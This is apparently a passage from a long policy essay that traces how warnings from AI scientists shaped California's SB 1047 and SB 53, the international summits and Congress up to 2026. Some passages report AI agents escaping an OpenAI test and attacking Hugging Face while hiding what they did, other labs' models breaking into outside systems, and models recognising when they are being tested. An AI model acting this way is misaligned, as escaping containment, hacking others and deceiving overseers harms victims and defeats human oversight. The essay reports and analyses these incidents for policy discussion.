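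A model had to pass both the computing and cost thresholds to be covered, so cheaper computing would have left more models outside the law. The *Science* paper estimated that chips were becoming about 1.4 times as cost-effective each year. At that rate, if $100 million bought 10^26 operations in 2024, it would buy about 5.4 times as many (1.4^5) in 2029. A model trained that year with 3 × 10^26 operations would cost about $56 million and fall outside the law. A state agency could have adjusted the computing threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold, apart from annual inflation adjustments.

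Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety plan with any trade secrets removed. Before releasing the model, the developer had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. That last category addressed part of what worries Hinton and Russell, and it didn't require proof that the model had intentions.

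Developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

The Attorney General could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to the public, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums were $10 million and $30 million. If a violation had not yet hurt anyone, the Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to comply.

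### How legislators weakened it

Wiener's first version required more of developers, including a "positive safety determination", which Foley & Lardner's *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* explains as a reasonable belief that a model neither had a hazardous capability nor came close to having one. By June the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. It also created a Frontier Model Division, a state office that would review developers' certificates and accredit their auditors.

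In mid-August the Assembly replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" in the bill, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The Assembly also exempted adaptations that cost less than $10 million and limited civil penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent threat. It removed the Frontier Model Division, leaving a nine-member board to approve regulations.

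The change from assurance to care mattered most. Assurance required a developer to have good grounds for saying that its model was safe enough. Reasonable care applied to the developer's conduct, so a company could meet that standard by taking sensible precautions and still release a dangerous model. A court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care could consider whether its safety plan was worse than its competitors'. If every company took poor precautions, one with average precautions might look careful, although under the bill this comparison would not settle the matter by itself. Russell was asking for mathematical proof of safety that summer, so the bill he supported fell far short of his own standard even before the amendments.

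### The scientists' letter

On 7 August, while the stricter version was still before the Assembly, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to Newsom and the leaders of both houses. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), they called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They stressed how little it demanded of companies, which would need no licence or permission from any agency, would assess their own risks, and would not automatically be liable if a catastrophe happened.

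The four said that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain, but that some catastrophic risks might emerge "within years, rather than decades". They gave no probability of disaster, but they predicted that rejecting the bill would look even more mistaken within a year, when more capable models had appeared.

They also answered the bill's critics. They wrote that start-ups had little to fear because few could spend $100 million on a model, and that companies would not escape the bill by leaving California because it applied to anybody who did business there. These are good answers, but their reply to investors who called the risks science fiction is weaker. They wrote that companies should not object to being held accountable if that were true. But a company has to pay its auditors and lawyers whether or not the danger is real, so it can sensibly object to a rule against something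 it thinks will never happen.

Much of the professors' argument was already familiar in Sacramento. In June, the Assembly committee's staff had written that the bill's risk assessments were "the bare minimum" Californians should expect, and had also pointed out that the bill required no licence. The professors mainly added their reputations. TIME published their letter as an exclusive, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* reported that a group of renowned experts had backed the bill. In press releases, Wiener's office called Hinton and Bengio the two most cited AI researchers of all time, but did not name Russell among the bill's supporters. Hinton also gave Wiener a separate statement asking for "legislation with real teeth".

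The amendments came about a week after the letter and left the bill weaker than what the four had called the "bare minimum", but Hinton still supported it. On 9 September he signed a statement with employees of several AI companies, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The signatories said that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons easier to obtain, and that companies could feasibly test for such dangers. The four may have chosen "bare minimum" for effect, or Hinton may have thought a weaker law was better than none.

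### The case against the bill

The best-known academic opponent was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had led the creation of ImageNet, the collection of photographs on which Hinton's students trained their network in 2012. She argued in *Fortune* in early August that developers can't foresee every misuse of a model, and that the bill would punish them for what other people did. She thought a compulsory off switch would discourage programmers from building on published models, since somebody might turn those models off. She also thought the bill would hurt universities, which depend on models that companies publish. Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine that he had enormous respect for Li's work but considered the bill a "light touch".

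Li's objection about the off switch doesn't fit the final text, which required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled, not those that others had downloaded. Her concern for universities is harder to answer. Given the $100 million threshold the professors cited, a university would rarely have to comply itself, but its researchers use models that companies publish, and companies might stop publishing them. A developer's tests had to cover changes that others might make later, including the removal of safeguards, so a company that could not rule out serious harm from a modified copy might keep the model private.

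Ng thought the bill made a more basic mistake by regulating a technology instead of its uses. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and nobody asks its maker to guarantee that it will never end up in a bomb. NetChoice (2024), a trade association, made the same complaint in a joint letter with other groups, and LeCun also objected to rules on research and development. He said the fears behind the bill were an illusion, so he considered even a light burden unjustified.

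Regulating the uses of AI works well for a hiring program, because the employer is easy to identify and the courts can compensate a rejected applicant. It works badly when someone uses AI to make a pathogen, because a person who plans to kill thousands of people may not care about punishment, and compensation comes too late. The developer is one of the few parties able to look for that danger beforehand, and the bill's supporters relied on developers' tests to find it. But two of those supporters, Hinton and Russell, had written with their co-authors in *Science* that tests can't reliably show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so a careful developer's model could pass every test and still be dangerous.

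Investors and business groups focused on the economy. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), an investment firm, told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead in AI. OpenAI also opposed it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill's requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Those efforts were largely guidance and voluntary commitments, whose content the bill would have made legally binding.

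Several Democrats in Congress who generally favour regulation also opposed the bill, which made it harder for Newsom to treat the dispute as one between business and the public. In a letter of 19 August published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), they welcomed the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's design.

### The votes and the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text by 30 to 9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom, who had until the end of September to decide, vetoed the bill on 29 September. Overriding the veto would have taken two thirds of each house. In the Assembly that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

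In his veto message, Newsom (2024) did not mention the professors, but he accepted several of their premises. He agreed that AI's capabilities were growing at "an impressive pace" and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He disagreed with those who said there was no problem to solve. He wanted safety protocols and enforceable consequences for bad actors, and thought California might be right to act without Congress.

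Newsom rejected the four professors' view that the evidence already justified the bill. They had argued that the state should require precautions while the risks were still uncertain. He wrote that any solution needed "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about where their abilities were heading. Because he also wanted to act before a catastrophe, he needed to say how much evidence would be enough, but he did not.

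Newsom also objected to using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He was right that the bill would miss a cheap model trained to design viruses, and that the agency in charge could not have lowered the cost threshold to include one. But this is a reason to widen the bill rather than veto it, since the veto left every model uncovered.

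His other main objection was that the bill ignored how people use a system, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them. This objection is less convincing for the harms in this bill than for a rule against biased decisions, where it would be sensible because bias matters more in a hospital than in a video game. If a shop's customer-service assistant runs on a model that can explain how to make a pathogen, a customer may be able to get those instructions from it. That risk depends on the model and its safeguards, not on what the shop uses it for.

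Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he said he would have welcomed this advice while the text could still be changed. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, blamed the influence of a rich industry. Newsom had certainly heard from that industry, and he opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But Olle had just lost a campaign against those companies, and opposition from Li and members of Congress gave Newsom other reasons to hesitate. The available accounts don't show which reason was decisive.

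That day Newsom asked three people to help design better rules, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). They were Li, whom his office called the "godmother of AI"; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Russell's university. Newsom had therefore rejected a bill that two of the most famous AI scientists supported, and sought advice from a famous AI scientist who had opposed it. Because experts publicly disagreed about the bill, he could have found expert support for either signing or vetoing it.

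### From the expert report to Senate Bill 53

The advisers' group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. The report did not endorse or oppose any bill. Reviewers of the March draft included Bengio and Lessig, as well as Narayanan, a leading critic of extinction forecasts. Hinton and Russell were not among the listed reviewers.

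The group's view of evidence was closer to the professors' than Newsom's veto might have suggested. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that governments can use theory and simulation as well as past harms, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous damage without watching one explode. They also found that evidence about weapons and loss of control had grown since the veto. One OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to a model because it could not rule out that they were needed. Some models could often detect when someone was testing them.

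The professors had predicted that the case for the bill would look stronger within a year, and this evidence largely supports them. But it doesn't show that the veto did any harm, because none of the catastrophes described in the bill had happened. The companies had also reported many of these findings themselves, though no law required it.

Bommasani and colleagues adopted the motto "trust but verify" and focused their recommendations on making companies disclose more, protecting whistleblowers and outside testers, and collecting reports of accidents. A 2024 index gave 14 leading developers an average score of only 31 percent for openness about what they did to reduce their models' risks. The group warned that openness alone often isn't enough to hold a company accountable, and called outside risk assessment essential.

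Wiener turned many of these recommendations into Senate Bill 53. The Senate gave it final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the earlier bill's computing threshold but few of its restrictions.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
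|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million |
| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Developer chooses its own standards, publishes them and must follow them |
| Model with an unreasonable risk | Developer may not release it | No ban |
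| Off switch | Required for copies the developer controls | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, after harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation, with no need to show harm |

SB 1047 would have let the state judge whether a developer was careful enough, whereas SB 53 mostly requires developers to explain what they do and then do what they said. A company can comply by promising little, but it can't quietly drop a promise it has made, and if it materially changes its plan, it must publish its reasons within 30 days. This goes further than voluntary commitments, which companies could abandon without being fined.

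Legislators weakened SB 53 before it reached Newsom, as they had SB 1047. In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed yearly audits starting in 2030 (*SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025). By September legislators had dropped the audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million to satisfy opponents, according to a later analysis by the committee. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company subject to it as a large developer.

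The law Newsom signed also defined an incident more narrowly than the July text did. Under the July text, a developer would have had to report any loss of control that damaged property, and any deception a model used to get around its developer's controls, unless a test had been designed to provoke it. Under the final law, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures somebody, and deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they hid what they were doing but hurt nobody physically. The earlier wording would probably have given OpenAI a clear duty to report the attack. Under the final wording, lawyers could argue about whether it showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

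SB 53 had support that its predecessor lacked. Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said the bill moved towards the principles in their report, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Anthropic called the bill's rules "practical safeguards" that made official what many companies already did, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures*. Like the early ban on CFCs in spray cans, the bill required something the industry could easily do.

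### What the scientists changed

The votes don't show that the professors' letter helped SB 1047. The Senate had already passed a stricter version by 32 to 1 in May, eleven weeks before the letter, and passed a weaker version by 30 to 9 after it. Opponents had organised over the summer, and the bill might have lost more votes if Hinton and Russell had stayed silent, but the roll call can't settle that. The wording moved away from what the professors wanted. Wiener said in August that he had accepted several changes proposed by Anthropic, so a company's objections visibly affected the text, whereas the professors' endorsement did not.

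Legislative records show more influence from other expert statements. The committee's June 2024 analysis began with a long quotation from *A Right to Warn*, the letter by AI company employees that Hinton and Russell had endorsed. The quotation included the letter's reference to human extinction. The July 2025 analysis of SB 53 cited the 2023 statement on extinction to explain why legislators should worry about loss of control. These citations show that staff found the statements useful, but not that the statements changed any legislator's mind. Staff often look for authorities to support a bill that its author already wants to pass.

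Whistleblower protection is the proposal that can be traced furthest. The employees asked for it in June 2024, and the four professors said in August that they "strongly endorse" the version in SB 1047. Bommasani and colleagues cited the employees' letter in their chapter on the subject, and SB 53 now forbids developers to punish employees who report a catastrophic risk, but only if their job involves managing such risks. Legislators removed contractors from the bill late in the process. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct.

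The professors' efforts contributed less directly to the rest of SB 53. Wiener based the bill on the report that Newsom commissioned when he vetoed SB 1047. Without SB 1047, Newsom would have had less reason to ask for advice. Hinton and Russell helped make SB 1047 prominent, but Wiener and the sponsors had written it and won the first Senate vote before the letter existed. The professors' support also didn't guarantee that a bill would pass. All four signed a letter for another California proposal, SB 813, which Hinton, Bengio and colleagues called the "most responsive, well-designed model yet", but it had not become law when Newsom signed SB 53.

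Bengio also reached California policymakers in a way that Hinton and Russell did not, by leading an international review of the evidence on AI safety. Its 96 expert writers recorded where they disagreed. Bommasani and colleagues based their account of AI's risks directly on the review, and the Assembly committee quoted its warning that governments may have to act before the evidence is complete. The professors had made much the same argument in their letter, but the review came from a panel that included people nominated by 30 countries, and it was not attached to a bill that Newsom had already rejected.

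## How the warnings reached national governments and international summits

The international review that California's advisers relied on began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when governments asked Bengio to lead an assessment of the evidence on AI safety. He, Hinton and Russell have since addressed national governments at summits, in open letters and in private. Several of their requests later appeared in official texts, but that alone doesn't show that the scientists were responsible, because companies, campaigners and other researchers were often asking for the same things.

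### Safety drops out of the summits

The second AI summit opened in Seoul on 21 May 2024, a day after Hinton, Russell and their co-authors published their plan in *Science*. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to publish safety frameworks. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model whose risks it could not keep below that level. Their plan in *Science* had included a call for similar "if-then" commitments.

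The published paper came too late to shape the Seoul commitments much, since officials and companies must have settled most of the text before it appeared. An earlier draft had been public since October 2023, but Anthropic had already adopted a similar policy that September. The scientists and the companies were more likely drawing on the same ideas. The commitments carried no penalties and let each company choose its own limits.

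By July Russell thought the summits were going backwards. He said in *AI: What If We Succeed?* that somebody appeared to have taken safety off their agenda. He did not say who, but he mentioned it alongside the drafting of the EU's AI Act. Some people had tried several times to define general-purpose systems as not being AI, which would have left them unregulated. Others had tried to delete the whole section on foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. Both efforts failed, and the Act does regulate such models.

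His complaint about the summits proved accurate. Britain had called its meeting the AI Safety Summit, but France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India called its meeting a year later the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. About 60 countries signed the closing statement. The United States and Britain refused, though British officials objected partly because it included too little about national security.

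Lobbying may have contributed to the change, but the hosts also had their own reasons. India's technology minister said during the New Delhi summit that the country expected more than $200 billion of AI investment within two years, according to Business Recorder's *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. A government that wants data centres may well prefer a meeting about growth. Most countries also have no company able to train a frontier model, so access to AI may matter more to them than rules that only a few American and Chinese companies would have to follow.

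Russell went to the summit in New Delhi even though the three earlier summits had produced only voluntary agreements from companies, as Business Recorder noted. "It really helps if each of the governments understand this issue," he said. In July 2024 he had complained that his field had no international association to speak for it and lobby. He helped found one, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris a few days before the 2025 summit.

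### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's review became the most lasting product of the Bletchley summit. He and his colleagues published an interim version just before the Seoul summit and the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025, before the Paris summit. A second report followed in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit. Governments commissioned the work and nominated members of its advisory panel, so in this case the link between scientists and governments is documented. The senior advisers to the 2025 edition included Hinton and Russell, as well as Narayanan, who thinks governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk.

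People with such different views could agree on the text only because it records their disagreements and recommends no laws or other policies. The lack of recommendations helped its reception in California. But a government that would rather wait can also find support for waiting in the text, and no government is obliged to respond to it. Similarly, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments created in 1988, has published reports for decades while emissions kept rising.

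### Letters from scientists and from staff

In October 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and the public strongly supports developing it. Nobody has said how to test either condition. Experts' estimates of the danger differ by factors of hundreds, so scientists might never agree enough for the ban to end.

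Eleven months later, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont unveiled a bill with the same aim. It would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A permanent ban goes further than the scientists' statement, which allowed for the ban to end. The shared aim suggests a connection, although when Sanders wrote to other senators about the dangers of AI two weeks before unveiling the bill, he pointed to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which had set off that month's public alarm.

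Employees of the leading AI companies published their own letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. More than 1,200 people signed within about a day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

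In the letter, people who run AI development asked for outside help to be able to slow it. Russell had offered an explanation in February, when he said that the companies' leaders wanted to stop but could not do so alone. The letter is some evidence that he was right, but weaker evidence that they would really stop, since they asked only for the means to slow down later.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Andrew Trask's count of the signatures on the first evening, which he compared with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. At Anthropic, 546 of 5,567 had signed, or 9.8 percent. The share was 3.3 percent at OpenAI, 1.9 percent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, and about 4 percent across all three companies. Employees who had not signed did not necessarily disagree, since some had probably not seen the letter yet, many do jobs unrelated to research,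 and others may have worried about their careers. The differences between companies are more informative than the overall share, and fit Anthropic's reputation as the company most concerned about safety.

AInauten's *Experts are warning* summarises an article in which Russell cited the employees' letter, which by then had 1,367 signatures, to counter the view that catastrophic risk is science fiction and a fringe concern. In 2023 people inside the companies had mostly relied on the authority of AI scientists, but here a scientist was relying on theirs. The summary also makes the fair criticism that the employees named no threshold at which anybody should halt a model.

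OpenAI and Anthropic responded before the government did. By September both had taken steps to pause training, partly in response to the concerns in the letter, Fortune (2026) later reported. In the week before the letter, a group of economists had called for stronger regulation, and Nvidia and other large technology firms had urged American policymakers not to ban openly published models, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. With so many different appeals arriving at once, it is hard to tell which ones officials acted on.

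About 400 scientists from 34 countries, Hinton and Bengio among them, published a further letter on 13 October about containment, which means keeping a model inside an isolated computer system while its developer tests it. In July AI agents had escaped from an OpenAI test and attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed that their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, according to BNN Bloomberg's *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). The scientists warned that future incidents would be "far more damaging" unless developers changed their methods at once. They wanted developers to keep any model with hacking abilities off the internet at first and to accept independent oversight. They also asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of failures, which it would eventually make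 public.

David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said in BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026) that scientists wrote this letter because models were breaking containment during tests. Scientists had already proposed an international body in September 2024, according to Fortune (2024). It would make states adopt minimum safeguards, including a register of models and "tripwires", and in the long term prevent the development of models that endanger the world. The 2026 request is narrower and costs companies less, since a developer can test a model in isolation and still sell it afterwards.

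Several official statements and actions from those weeks that look like replies to the letter came before it, so the letter can't have caused them. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" by the end of September. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said on 9 October that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Reuters' *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Two days later, the Trump administration stopped blocking American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models.

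Some of its signatories had more direct ways to reach a government. They included the two leaders of the research programme at the Canadian AI Safety Institute and Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the *Science* paper, whom the Canadian prime minister had recently named to his AI advisory council. LeCun, who did not sign, has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures. That view is also a good reason to want better containment, even for someone who thinks fears of extinction are absurd.

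### An hour with the senators

Hinton put his case to American senators on 16 September 2026, in a private one-hour briefing that Sanders arranged. The other invited speakers were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Sanders told his colleagues that Congress needed "SERIOUS discussions" about AI and referred them to Coxon's post, according to *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026). That post, a protest by an insider, had prompted the briefing.

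Sanders already supported legislation to pause AI development, so he needed no persuading. Hinton later said the briefing had made him slightly more optimistic about politics. He added that the senators who came were already more concerned than most and were not representative of Congress, according to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). The briefing may have given sympathetic senators better arguments, but it could not persuade those who did not attend.

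According to Ma, Hinton told reporters afterwards that Congress might have only one year left to impose safety measures. In October he said one or two years remained, and he told the *Guardian* that people had only "a couple of years" to adapt. These deadlines are loose, like his probabilities, but they fit his 2024 forecast fairly well. In that forecast, AI could become smarter than people as early as 2028, and a law passed in late 2027 would barely be in force by then. But if Congress has done nothing by September 2027 and nothing terrible has happened, his critics will cite the one-year deadline as another failed prediction, like the one he made about radiologists.

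He told the *Atlantic* that the senators responded best to an argument comparing AI to medicines. A drug company can't declare its own product safe. It has to give its evidence to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to allow the drug on the market. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Hinton was soon publicly calling for a similar system for AI. This was a large change in his position, because in 2024 he had praised California's bill partly for not requiring a licence. According to Huxiu, the idea came up at the briefing and Hinton approved of it, so it is unclear whether he suggested it to the senators or got it from them. Russell had made the same comparison to the Senate in 2023.

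The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, which is slow by the standards of AI. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow almost sevenfold in that time. If a model's review took that long, the company's own staff would have stopped using the model well before it was approved. A faster review would have to rely on tests that recent models can often recognise as tests.

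Requiring approval before release would also not cover harm done during testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had them, so a licence to sell the model would not have prevented the attack. The containment standards in the October letter suit that danger better. Bengio's proposal that developers show a system is safe to train would also cover it, but is much harder to satisfy.

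### Congress before and after the briefing

Senators from both parties were already negotiating a safety bill when Hinton arrived. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), published six days before the briefing, reported that they might introduce it within a week. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Hinton's visit therefore can't explain why senators were drafting bills. It could have helped to get one passed, but by the morning of the briefing the window to act before November's elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

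The talks then stalled. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said on 29 September that the parties still had no agreement and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election. "I'm frustrated by that," he said (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

The next day a Senate subcommittee heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who had signed *A Right to Warn* in 2024. In his testimony (Kokotajlo 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*), he gave about a 50 percent chance that companies will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. People would then be like the board of directors of a company made up entirely of AIs, and would depend on the AIs to explain what was going on. An ordinary company's board can at least call in other people to check what it is told. Kokotajlo's testimony is one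 of the few clear links between the warnings of 2024 and the Congress of 2026, though he was a company employee rather than a professor.

Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that other members of Congress promoted their own ideas that month. The table compares three of these proposals with the scientists' earlier requests.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Closest earlier request from the scientists |
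|---|---|---|
| Kill-switch bill (Representative Ted Lieu) | A switch in every AI system that lets a person turn it off | An off switch, which Russell asked for in 2023 and 2024 |
| Superintelligence bill (Senator Bernie Sanders) | A permanent ban, and a new department to police the industry | The October 2025 statement, which asked for a ban that could end |
| Special committee on AI (Senator Ruben Gallego) | Members from both parties, working on AI alone | No close match |

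The first two are close to what the scientists had asked for, but this is weak evidence of their influence, because factory machines have long had emergency stop buttons and a legislator's staff could think of one for AI independently of Russell. Congress was not close to adopting any of the three. Some members privately disliked even the committee, because it might clash with existing committees over jurisdiction. Many Democrats were already putting the subject off until 2027, when they hoped to control at least one chamber. That would leave the new Congress about eight months before Hinton's deadline.

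### The White House and the companies

The White House acted sooner than Congress and asked less of the companies. On 29 September, the day that Cruz's standstill became public, President Trump met AI executives, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed an accord that commits them to voluntary safety measures. Reuters noted that it has no formal means of enforcement. Two weeks later, the scientists dismissed such voluntary commitments as inadequate in their October letter.

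Hinton and Russell had backed a much stricter bill in California two years earlier, but Newsom vetoed it. It would have required outside audits and let the state sue careless companies.

Hinton apparently had little to do with the accord. Only timing links the scientists' warnings to the accord and to the decision to let Britain's institute test American models. Huang, who stood beside Trump at the announcement, had said the week before that all of Hinton's predictions were wrong. According to Constantin, Hinton told the *Guardian* in October that Trump understood "almost nothing" about AI. The White House preferred to deal with executives, so Amodei's fears probably influenced it more than any professor's did.

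### Chinese officials and the fear of falling behind

China's government has endorsed some of the same concerns. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023, and China signed the Bletchley declaration that November. The declaration focused on the most capable general-purpose models and said that substantial risks might come from unintended problems of control, partly because nobody fully understood what these models could do.

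This is very close to what Hinton and Russell say, and their views could plausibly have reached Chinese officials through other scientists. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University co-wrote the *Science* paper with them, and Russell helped to convene the meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines in 2024. But China signed the declaration months before those meetings and the paper's publication, so neither explains why it signed. China also has a competitive motive, whether or not its officials are afraid of AI. Its best models are some months behind America's, so it would gain from anything that slowed American developers.

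China's position matters in Washington because American companies have often argued that regulation would give China the lead. Russell mocked this argument in 2024 with his story of the passenger birds. The argument is weaker if Chinese officials fear the same outcome and might accept limits too, but that doesn't refute it, because a government can sign a declaration of concern and still let its companies keep racing, as the American government has done.

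### Why 2026 and not 2024

Congress became alarmed in September 2026, when Hinton and Russell had already been warning officials for more than three years, so their warnings can't explain the timing. Dozens of members called for urgent action within days of Coxon's resignation, which Solender attributes to Coxon and the Anthropic employees who backed him. Senators of both parties also demanded information from OpenAI about the attack on Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

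The earlier warnings may also have affected what legislators thought the attack meant. When CrowdStrike's faulty update shut down computers around the world in 2024, Congress held a hearing and nobody proposed to ban anything. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody physically, yet it led to talk of kill switches and a ban on superintelligence. One reason is that the agents, unlike the update, acted without instructions. Another may be that legislators had heard from famous scientists for three years that AI might one day escape its makers, so they took the attack as a first sign of that. This is a guess, but it would explain why senators wanted to hear from Hinton, who had no special knowledge of the incident.

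Not all of the companies' warnings called for regulation. In *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, OpenAI warned that hospitals and water treatment plants were at risk from AI-enabled attacks in the coming months, and asked for a surge of work on defences. That work would also need AI, which OpenAI sells. But according to Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, OpenAI was the company most supportive of the Senate's talks on a safety bill, so lobbying alone does not explain the deadlock. Disagreement between the parties and a lack of time were enough to cause it. On 11 September, the House had only four working days left before the election. Lobbying may better explain why the result was a set of promises that the companies had helped to make and nobody could enforce.

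Alarming forecasts also put some legislators off. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility. The lawmaker supported the special committee on AI because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn the subject when a committee could "do that work for me".
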